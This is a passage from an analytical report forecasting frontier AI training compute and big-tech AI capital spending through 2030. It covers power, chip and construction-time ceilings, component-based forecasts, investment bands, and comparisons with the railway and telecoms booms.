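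The power forecast cannot be firmly checked yet, because a site's capacity does not show how much of it a developer uses for one run. The forecast's most uncertain input is the growth of compute. If the record for training compute only reaches 10^27 FLOP in January 2027, it will have grown 1.6x a year since Grok 4. In that case, if efficiency and run length grow as forecast, the power needed for the largest run will have risen by only about 5% a year.

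## Adding limits from power, chips and construction time

Percentiles of past growth cannot reflect a limit that has never slowed growth. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, on 16,000 H100s that needed about 27 megawatts, roughly what 23,000 American households use. Power companies can supply that easily, so we can learn little from the record up to 2024 about what happens when a run needs several gigawatts. A low path based on a low percentile doesn't solve the problem, because it only repeats the slow years, when growth was slow for other reasons.

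Forecasters can add a limit by capping each path at an estimated ceiling, by letting growth slow as scale rises, or by forecasting the components of compute and multiplying them.

### A ceiling for 2030

A capped path follows the growth path until it meets the ceiling:

compute = the smaller of the growth path and the ceiling

Because the ceiling is itself uncertain, a simulation draws a new one for each path.

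In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow.

- **Power.** The study projected that US data centres would grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030 and that uses other than AI would take 60. If the best-supplied company had a third of the remaining 30 and put 80% of its share into one run, that run would get about 8 gigawatts.
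- **Chips.** The main bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor in one unit. The study expected chip production to grow 30% to 100% a year.
- **Data.** Developers were assumed to use 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute is then 0.3 × tokens², so a 50-fold range in the available data becomes a 2,500-fold range in compute.
- **Latency.** A model has to finish one batch of data before it starts the next, and signals take time to travel between chips. A run of fixed length therefore has room for only so many batches.

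The last column below shows how fast training compute would have to grow on average, starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, to reach each range by the end of 2030.

| Limit | Largest feasible run in 2030, FLOP (80% range) | Growth per year from Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2.0x to 4.5x |
| Chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 2.6x to 5.3x |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 2.4x to 10x |
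| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 | 4.9x to 9.2x |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, which is the middle of the power range on a logarithmic scale. Six years of 4x annual growth from the largest runs of 2024, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, would reach the same level. The study therefore found that past growth could continue to the end of the decade, but it did not settle whether companies would pay for it.

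The lowest of several uncertain limits tends to fall below the middle of any one limit's range. If the four limits were independent and roughly lognormal, the lowest would have a median of about 1 × 10^29 FLOP, and a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would have about a one in three chance of staying within all four. Epoch AI's model assumes that some inputs, such as growth in data-centre power and chip production, move together, which narrows this gap. A simulation should apply whichever limit is lowest on each path, instead of always using the one with the lowest median.

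### Current growth against the ceiling

From 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, five and a half years of steady growth gives these levels at the end of 2030:

| Growth per year | Training compute, end of 2030 | Compared with 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2 × 10^29 | About equal |
| 4x | 1 × 10^30 | 5 times as high |
| 5x | 3.5 × 10^30 | 17 times as high |

The 5x path passes the ceiling of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in early 2029, and the 4x path passes it in late 2029. When Epoch AI did the study, growth of 4x a year led exactly to the ceiling, but it now overshoots because Grok 4 was well above the 4x trend.

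Suppose average growth is lognormal, with a 10th percentile of 3x and a 90th percentile of 5x. Without a cap, the band for the end of 2030 runs from 2 × 10^29 to 3.5 × 10^30 FLOP, with a median of 9 × 10^29. Adding Epoch AI's power range as an independent, lognormal ceiling lowers the band to between 2 × 10^28 and 9 × 10^29, with a median of 1.7 × 10^29. The cap lowers the median by a factor of five. It also widens the band from a factor of 17 to a factor of 44, because the ceiling is less certain than the growth rate.

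### What has changed since 2024

A power ceiling centred on 2 × 10^29 FLOP now looks too low. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts in late 2025. According to Epoch AI, about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, which suggests roughly 22 gigawatts there. The 2024 study's central projection was that the country would reach 30 gigawatts only in 2030. The figures may not cover exactly the same equipment, but the difference in timing is large.

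Individual sites have also grown quickly. The study expected the largest campuses of 2030 to have 1 to 5 gigawatts. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, it would rise from about 1.1 gigawatts in mid-2026 to 5 gigawatts in spring 2028. In October 2025, Epoch AI described how developers could spread a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, though it expected companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

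The chip limit has loosened too. The study estimated that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. A world supply of about 100 million would be enough if one developer could get a fifth of it. Chipmakers had sold a total of about 20 million by the end of 2025. If that total grows 2.5x a year, it will pass 100 million in late 2027.

Limits over the next two years may be tighter. The International Energy Agency reports that bottlenecks are making the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, despite booming investment. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA sees more room for high growth after 2030, once suppliers have expanded. Epoch AI expects no data centre to have much more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The largest site it projects for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million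 H100-equivalents.

Using all of Hyperion for 100 days at 40% of peak speed would provide about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or growth of about 3.2x a year from Grok 4. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic could double the total and raise growth to 4.1x a year. To sustain growth of 5x a year until then, a developer would need to train for longer or combine several sites.

The power limit also depends partly on price and time. The 2024 study noted that companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, and estimated that by 2030 power would add about 40% to the cost of the chips. But new transmission lines typically take about ten years, and connecting a new plant to the US grid took five years on average. A company that plans early and pays more can therefore raise its power limit for 2030, but it has much less control over its limit for 2027.

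### Growth that slows with scale

Under a ceiling, growth continues at full speed until it suddenly stops. In another Epoch AI analysis, growth slows gradually because bigger projects take longer to build. The analysis argues that investors will not commit a thousand times today's spending at once, but will expand in steps of perhaps tenfold and wait to see what each step earns before paying for the next. How long they wait depends on the lead time, which runs from planning a project to releasing the model.

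| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

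One rough estimate is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, and the amount was growing 2.2x a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With the longer lead times, the date moves to about 2035 and average growth over the period falls to roughly 1.5x a year.

The estimate of one year for each tenfold increase rests on very few points. A straight line through the middle of each row, counting rental as $30 million, rises by about that much. Without the new chip factory, which no AI developer has yet had to wait for, the line rises by only about nine months. The paper treats an increase of four months as plausible.

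They also give reasons why the slowdown could be weaker. Better benchmarks might show investors what a model is worth before its release. Companies can apply for permits before they have the funding, and a government could pay to speed up construction. xAI built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when similar projects usually took one to two years. Robots and AI-assisted design might eventually shorten construction further. The authors still expect a slowdown, but they are less sure how large it will be.

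Spending has sped up so far. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure. This is evidence against using 2.2x as the starting rate, but a single year can't refute an argument about the next ten years, especially since the longest lead times apply at scales that OpenAI has not reached.

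The model describes a company's total compute, but the company's largest training run can grow faster than that total for a while. According to the paper, training runs could keep growing 5x a year for one or two more years if developers gave them a larger share of their chips. OpenAI, for example, had room to do this because most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If the largest run starts at 20% of a company's chips and grows 5x a year while the total grows 3x, it would need half the chips in less than two years and all of them in about three.

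A forecaster can apply the same idea to a band by making each tenfold increase take longer than the one before. At 5x a year, the first tenfold increase from Grok 4 takes 1.4 years. If each later one takes a year longer than the last, training compute reaches 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP at the end of 2030, instead of the 3.5 × 10^30 it would reach at a constant 5x a year. If each takes only six months longer, it reaches 3.8 × 10^29, about a ninth of the figure at constant growth.

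### Forecasting the components

The third method replaces the growth rate of compute with separate forecasts of the things that produce it. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, did this for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario. Chips would become 1.35x more efficient each year, and factories would produce 1.65x as many, measured by chip area. Together these give growth of about 2.25x a year in the world's AI compute, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The leading company's share would also grow 1.5x a year, so its own compute would grow

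2.25 × 1.5 = 3.4x a year

The 3.4x figure therefore applies to one company, although Kumar and Manning used it for all AI compute in their forecast of model counts. Using 2.25x would have lowered their weighted growth rate from 4.1x to 3.3x.

For the production figure, Dean expected capacity for packaging and high-bandwidth memory to double each year, then divided that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. After 2027, the supply of wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut chips, would slow production growth from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year. This limit had not yet affected AI chips, which used at most 3% of the relevant production lines in 2023, so no percentile of past growth could reflect it.

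Later estimates for 2025 allow a first check.

| Quantity | Forecast, April 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running |
| Power capacity of AI data centres, end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | About 30 gigawatts |
| Growth in the leading company's compute | 3.4x a year | About 4x (OpenAI in 2025) |

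The compute forecast was close, but the power forecast was only about half the later estimates. Dean's figures imply 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and the later estimates imply about 1.5. Forecasting each component separately lets forecasters trace an error like this to one input and correct it without changing the rest. If they had fitted a single growth rate to total power, they could have seen only that the total was wrong.

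Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, published in June 2026, revises the longer-term path, measuring compute by the power it needs. Yearly growth falls from 3.4x historically to about 2.2x now and 1.25x by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The historical 3.4x is unrelated to Dean's figure for the leading company. The AI Futures Project had projected 435 gigawatts of AI compute for 2030. The revised forecast is about 370 gigawatts in 2031, about 12 times the level at the start of 2026.

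Computation grows faster than power use because chips become about 1.4x more energy-efficient each year. If power grows 1.25x a year, computation therefore grows about 1.75x. Dean's rates for the years after 2027 give a similar result of 1.25 × 1.35, or about 1.7x.

These rates are a reason to set the low path below today's hardware growth of 2.5x a year. If training compute grows 2.5x a year until the end of 2027 and 1.7x a year after that, it reaches 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP at the end of 2030. With 2.5x growth throughout, it would reach about three times that amount.

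### Where the judgement goes

All three methods replace a judgement about the growth rate with judgements about other numbers. The inputs to Epoch AI's 2024 study rest on published evidence and the authors' "own guesses and intuitions". Small differences in those inputs can have large effects. Epoch AI considered it achievable for US data-centre capacity to grow by 10% to 30% a year, which would take it from 40 gigawatts in 2024 to between 71 and 193 gigawatts in 2030. Subtracting 60 gigawatts for other uses leaves 11 to 133 gigawatts for AI. The high estimate of total capacity is less than three times the low one, but the high estimate of power for AI is about twelve times the low one.

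Europe 2031's check on its own forecast depends just as much on one assumption, the share of EUV capacity that goes to AI chips. It estimates that if all of that capacity went to AI chips, the world's EUV machines could produce enough for 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI compute between 2026 and 2031. Half of the capacity would support 390 to 430 gigawatts, enough for the forecast. But the energy analytics company Enverus estimates that AI used 20% to 25% of EUV capacity in 2025 and will use about 30% by 2030. A 30% share would support only 230 to 260 gigawatts, which is too little for the forecast, since it requires a share of at least 40%.

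The choice of curve can also build in a slowdown. An earlier draft of Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* started from the AI Futures Project's newer figure of 300 gigawatts for 2030 and extended it by a year with a logistic curve, which always flattens towards a maximum. The 1.25x growth in the final year is therefore partly a result of using that curve.

A band that adds only limits leaves out the possibility of faster growth, as does a mixture that allows only for slowdowns. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists changes in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons growth would depart from its trend. It also lists automated research and development, which could speed growth up.

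Judgements about ceilings are easier to check than a choice between percentiles, because figures for data-centre capacity, chip sales and construction times become known every year, long before anyone can score a forecast for 2030. A capped band should therefore come with the range assumed for the ceiling and the share of paths that reach it. In the simulation with Epoch AI's power range, the ceiling limits about three paths in four, so the result is mostly a forecast of electricity supply.

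## Bands for AI investment

Companies can ease limits on power and chips by paying more, so every band for training compute depends on an assumption about how much they will spend. An investment band expresses that assumption in dollars. People use "AI investment" to mean several different sums, so an analyst has to choose one before making the band.

### Four kinds of spending

| What the money pays for | Recent figure | Growth per year |
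|---|---|---|
| One training run | About $490 million for Grok 4, at an assumed $2 per H100-hour | 2.4x (from 2016) |
| Hardware of a leading supercomputer | $7 billion for xAI's Colossus, March 2025 | 1.9x |
| One developer's compute for a year | $50 billion planned by OpenAI for 2026 | About 3x |
| Capital spending of the largest technology companies | $416 billion in 2025 (four companies) | 1.7x since 2023 (five companies) |

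The first growth rate comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) by Ben Cottier and colleagues. They measured the cost of a training run as its energy plus the part of the chips' value that the run uses up, since the same chips go on to train other models. On that basis, GPT-4 cost about $40 million to train, although the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. Cottier and colleagues expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

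Pilz and colleagues measured the purchase price of whole systems. If that price keeps growing 1.9x a year, the leading supercomputer of June 2030 will cost about $200 billion.

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the 3x growth in a developer's compute spending is OpenAI's rate, and Anthropic's is 4x. Both companies rent most of their chips from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When Amazon buys chips for Anthropic, the cost counts as Amazon's capital spending that year and then reappears in Anthropic's bills over several years, so adding Amazon's capital spending to Anthropic's compute spending would count the chips twice.

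### A band from ten years of capital spending

Capital spending is money spent on assets that last for years, such as buildings and servers. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had far more of it in 2025 than any other company, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. The totals up to 2024 in the table below are sums of figures from the companies' filings, collected in Finboard's *Alphabet Inc.GOOGL*, *AMAZON COM INC【AMZN】Cash flow*, *Meta Platforms, Inc. (META) Cash flow* and *MICROSOFT CORP (MSFT) Cash flow*.

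| Year | Capital spending of the four, billions of dollars | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 23 | |
| 2016 | 30 | 1.30x |
| 2017 | 40 | 1.34x |
| 2018 | 64 | 1.60x |
| 2019 | 69 | 1.08x |
| 2020 | 93 | 1.34x |
| 2021 | 125 | 1.34x |
| 2022 | 150 | 1.20x |
| 2023 | 140 | 0.93x |
| 2024 | 217 | 1.55x |
| 2025, with leases | 416 (251 in 2024 on the same basis) | 1.66x |
| 2026, planned | 720 to 740 | About 1.75x |

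The totals depend on accounting choices. The figures for 2025 include finance leases, which work much like buying equipment on credit. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) cites a lower count of $359 billion for 2025. Through 2024, the table uses Microsoft's fiscal year, which ends in June, and this matters when spending grows quickly. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q2* and its annual figures together give cash purchases of $83 billion for calendar 2025, 29% more than in the fiscal year that ended that June. The growth factors depend less on these choices, as long as both years use the same definition.

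The record is also an imperfect measure of AI investment. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and its cloud business accounted for only $96.5 billion of the $134.7 billion it spent in 2025. Meta, by contrast, owns 20% of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas and will lease the sites when they are ready. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their expected cost at $41 billion, most of which will never appear in Meta's capital spending.

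At the end of 2025, R's default rule applied to the ten growth factors would have given a low rate of 1.07x, a central rate of 1.34x and a high rate of 1.61x. The band for 2026 would have run from about $440 billion to $670 billion. The four companies had already spent over $515 billion by September, and their plans for the full year exceed the top of the band by at least $50 billion. Even the fastest past rate, 1.66x, would have given only $690 billion. A single miss doesn't discredit the method, because by the rank argument the next of eleven exchangeable years has a one in eleven chance of being the fastest. But 2024, 2025 and 2026 are three of the four fastest years on record, which suggests that growth moved to a higher rate after 2023.

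Adding the $730 billion planned for 2026 to the record raises the low and high growth rates slightly. The table below compounds these growth rates to 2030. Its last column compares each result with the four companies' operating cash flow, which is the cash their businesses generate before capital spending. That cash flow was $580 billion in 2025 and would reach about $2.1 trillion in 2030 if it grew 29% a year, the recent rate for these four companies and Oracle.

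| Path | Growth per year | 2027 | 2030 | 2030, as a multiple of cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.08x | $0.8 trillion | $1.0 trillion | 0.5 |
| Central | 1.34x | $1.0 trillion | $2.4 trillion | 1.1 |
| High | 1.66x | $1.2 trillion | $5.5 trillion | 2.7 |
| Growth planned for 2026, repeated | 1.8x | $1.3 trillion | $7.8 trillion | 3.7 |

If each year's growth is independent of the others, an 80% range for 2030 is narrower, about $1.4 trillion to $4.3 trillion. In both versions, the companies' own cash flow would have to grow much faster than it does now to fund the upper part of the band.

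### When an extrapolation becomes unaffordable

The last row starts from the top of the companies' plans for 2026 and repeats that year's growth four times. Epoch AI equates $1 trillion a year with almost 1% of world output and 3% of US output. Spending of $7.8 trillion by four companies would therefore be about 7% of current annual world output, or nearly a quarter of US output.

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used this kind of argument in *AI and Compute* (2022). They took OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time for the compute used in the largest training runs and calculated what that compute would cost at cloud prices. A model on that trend would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021, and by 2026 the largest model would have cost more than US GDP. They concluded that growth could continue at that pace for a few years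 at most and might already have begun to slow.

They were right about the trend. On the rental estimate above, the cost of a training run reached about $450 million with Grok 4, more than three years later than the trend line projected. Yet training compute still grew about 4.3x a year between GPT-3 and Grok 4, so a forecaster who took the affordability argument as a reason to expect compute to level off would have been badly wrong. Such an argument can show that a growth rate must end by a certain date, but it gives no estimate of the rate that follows.

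It also gives only a loose limit on spending today. If the four companies' spending grew 1.8x a year from $740 billion in 2026, it wouldn't pass the present output of the United States until 2033. The companies' cash flow is a much tighter limit, although they can exceed it for as long as investors will lend to them or buy new shares.

### Why dollars and compute need separate bands

Compute grows faster than spending because each dollar buys more of it every year. If chips keep becoming about 1.3x more cost-effective a year and spending grows 1.34x a year, as in the central path, the amount of new computing power bought grows about 1.75x a year.

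The same calculation can test a compute band. If computing power per dollar improves at that rate, spending would have to grow 1.9x a year to keep the computing power of new chips growing at its recent 2.5x a year. That is faster than in any year of the record, and spending would reach about $10 trillion in 2030. This may overstate the spending needed, because capital spending has grown only about 1.7x a year. Computing power per dollar of capital spending has therefore recently grown closer to 1.45x a year, perhaps because companies put a larger share of the money into chips. Even at 1.45x, sustaining growth of 2.5x would take about $6.4 trillion in 2030. A compute path in which hardware grows 2.5x a year to 2030 therefore implies investment above the high path in the table.

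Spending also responds to decisions by boards, lenders and shareholders in a way that chip performance doesn't. In the first nine months of 2026, capital spending by the four companies and Oracle doubled, rising by about $280 billion to $556.9 billion, according to a Reuters analysis reported in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). Higher operating cash flow covered about $120 billion of the increase, and the companies saved another $68 billion by cutting share buybacks. They can't repeat that saving, because only $13.6 billion of buybacks remained. A growth rate taken from 2026 therefore partly reflects a source of money that won't be available for further growth.

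Announced spending can also differ from actual spending. Microsoft cut its plan for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers delivered data centre capacity late. Meta had spent $86 billion by September, including $35 billion in the third quarter, and would have to spend $49 billion to $59 billion in the last quarter to meet its plan. The 2026 row in the record is therefore provisional. An analyst who scores a band against announcements could record a miss even if actual spending ends up inside the band.

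### Commitments and revenue against cash flow

In late 2026 there is strong evidence both that spending will keep rising and that it is becoming harder to finance.

Companies have already promised much of the money. Fitzgerald reports that Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion in other obligations and leases that had not started. The purchase commitments alone are more than four times its 2026 capital spending, but they also cover inventory and energy. Such contracts make a sudden stop costly, although suppliers sometimes agree to delay or renegotiate them.

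Demand is growing quickly too. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. The total is somewhat inflated because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its share. Revenue growth is also limited by what customers can afford. According to the same paper, revenue that tripled every year would equal the present world economy in about six years.

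Cloud revenue in the third quarter was 39% higher than a year earlier at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google, according to 王 (2026) in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. Microsoft's customers have signed contracts for a further $677 billion of products and services. Part of the cloud companies' growth comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, so cloud revenue and developers' revenue are not independent evidence of demand.

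The strain appears in free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital spending. In the third quarter it was about −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet and −$2.1 billion at Meta. Only Microsoft's was positive, at $18.6 billion. The four companies' combined twelve-month free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. 王 reports that the rating agency S&P expects free operating cash flow for a group of these four plus Oracle and SpaceX to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only around 2029.

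Companies are turning to outside investors to fill the gap. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says that Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion. The chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom were to support Meta's sale. Money from suppliers keeps orders coming but exposes them to losses if their customers can't pay. According to the same report, SpaceX plans to invest $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027. If it spends close to that, a band based on the original four companies will miss a large part of the total.

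Shareholders reacted more harshly as the year went on. Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% in July, after it raised its spending plan and reported its first negative free cash flow since going public, according to Fortune (2026). In October it left the plan unchanged, but its shares fell more than 12% in a day, a one-day record. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) puts the loss at nearly $500 billion. Search advertising had also slowed, and AI features had made the search engine less profitable, so spending explains only part of the fall. The four companies together lost almost $900 billion in market value after their results.

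*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, August 2026) argued that money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the leading developers, because Anthropic's plans seemed to be attracting enough finance. The autumn's events weaken this argument more for 2028 and later than for 2027, since companies have already arranged much of the construction planned for 2027.

### What companies plan to spend

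Companies' plans are the main alternative to past growth rates, and they can be compared with other forecasts for 2026.

| Forecast of capital spending in 2026 | Made in | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' consensus | Early 2025 | About $310 billion |
| Analysts' consensus | Later in 2025 | $518 billion |
| Percentile band, central and high paths | End of 2025 | $560 billion and $670 billion |
| The four companies' plans | Early 2026 | $640 billion or more |
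| Epoch AI's trend, five companies | Early 2026 | $770 billion |
| The four companies' plans | October 2026 | $720 billion to $740 billion |

The two consensus figures come from Barton's *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, published by the investment firm Coatue. The groups of companies differ slightly, but the analysts' errors are far larger than that difference. The companies' own earlier plans were closer, though still at least 11% below their latest plans.

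The best forecast was a simple trend. Epoch AI fitted a line to quarterly spending by the four companies and Oracle since the second quarter of 2023 and found growth of 72% a year, with a 90% interval of 66% to 78%. *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, also by Epoch AI, notes that companies and analysts then expected slower growth than the trend. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Epoch AI had projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, against actual spending of $156.1 billion. Forecasting one quarter is an easy test, since a company has ordered most of a quarter's equipment before the quarter begins. The full-year figure is stronger evidence, but it covers a single year in which the boom continued, and a trend fitted only to boom years can't show when the boom will end.

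Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have all said they will spend more in 2027. 王 cites an industry estimate of $1.3 trillion for that year, and Fitzgerald considers $1 trillion likely. These figures would mean growth of about 1.4x to 1.8x, which ranges from the central path to somewhat above the high one.

Analysts expect spending to level off after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows $1.1 trillion in 2027 and $1.2 trillion in 2030, which is close to the low path. Analysts' earlier forecasts were far too low, so this is weak evidence that growth will stop. The leveling off in the forecast may partly reflect how few companies publish plans that far ahead.

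OpenAI has made longer projections. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reconstructed OpenAI's spending on research and training compute since 2018 and extended it to 2030 using the company's projections, as reported in the press. They converted dollars into FLOP by assuming that price-performance would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical pace until around 2028 and then more slowly.

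They modelled what a slowdown would do to AI progress, in a scenario they call primarily illustrative. In their model, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving one rate halves the other. The model assumes that progress in algorithms depends on compute for experiments and not on researchers' labour, so it would fail if AI systems could speed up research without more compute.

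For an investment band, the most useful part of the study is the projected path, because it lets growth change within the forecast period, which constant percentile rates can't do. But OpenAI made the projection for its own planning in 2025, without knowing how quickly its revenue would grow in 2026. Its spending plan for 2026 shows no sign of a slowdown, which is consistent with the projection, where growth slows only from 2028.

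### What past booms add

AI investment fell only once in the ten-year record, by 7% in 2023, so even the low path grows 8% a year. Earlier investment booms ended in much larger falls.

During Britain's railway mania, railway shares peaked in 1845 and lost roughly two thirds of their value by 1850. Construction spending peaked in 1847, two years after share prices, at around 7% of national output. Parliament authorised about 4,500 miles of new line in 1846 and only 16 in 1849. Companies never built about a third of the mileage authorised during the mania, another case in which announced investment exceeded actual spending.

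Spending by US telecoms companies peaked at about $120 billion in 2000, a little over 1% of national output, and had roughly halved by 2003. The Nasdaq share index fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Equipment makers such as Lucent had lent heavily to their customers and suffered when those customers failed.

By the same measure, the four companies plan to spend the equivalent of about 2.2% of US output in 2026, some of it abroad. This is about twice the telecoms peak and a third of the railway peak. Two booms can't establish a ceiling or show that AI spending is close to its own peak, but they do suggest how a boom can end. S&P Global (2026) describes a cycle that turns when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. That depends on interest rates and expected profits, which a record of past growth rates doesn't include.

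Many telecoms companies of the late 1990s had little profit and large debts, whereas the four technology companies have large profitable businesses and could cut spending back to what their cash flow supports. Their customers OpenAI and Anthropic are in a weaker position because they still depend on outside funding. The railway case suggests that a fall in share prices, like that of autumn 2026, could come a year or two before a fall in spending.

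A band for 2030 should therefore include at least one path on which spending rises and then falls. If the four companies spend $1.1 trillion in 2027 and their spending then halves in three years, as telecoms spending did, they will spend $550 billion in 2030. That is little more than half the level on the low path, and less than they plan to spend in 2026.

The effect on compute would be much smaller. With chips becoming 1.3x more cost-effective each year, $550 billion in 2030 would buy about 10% more compute than $1.1 trillion does in 2027. The world's stock of AI compute would still grow, though far more slowly than it does now. A low path for investment can therefore include a collapse without the low path for installed compute ever falling.
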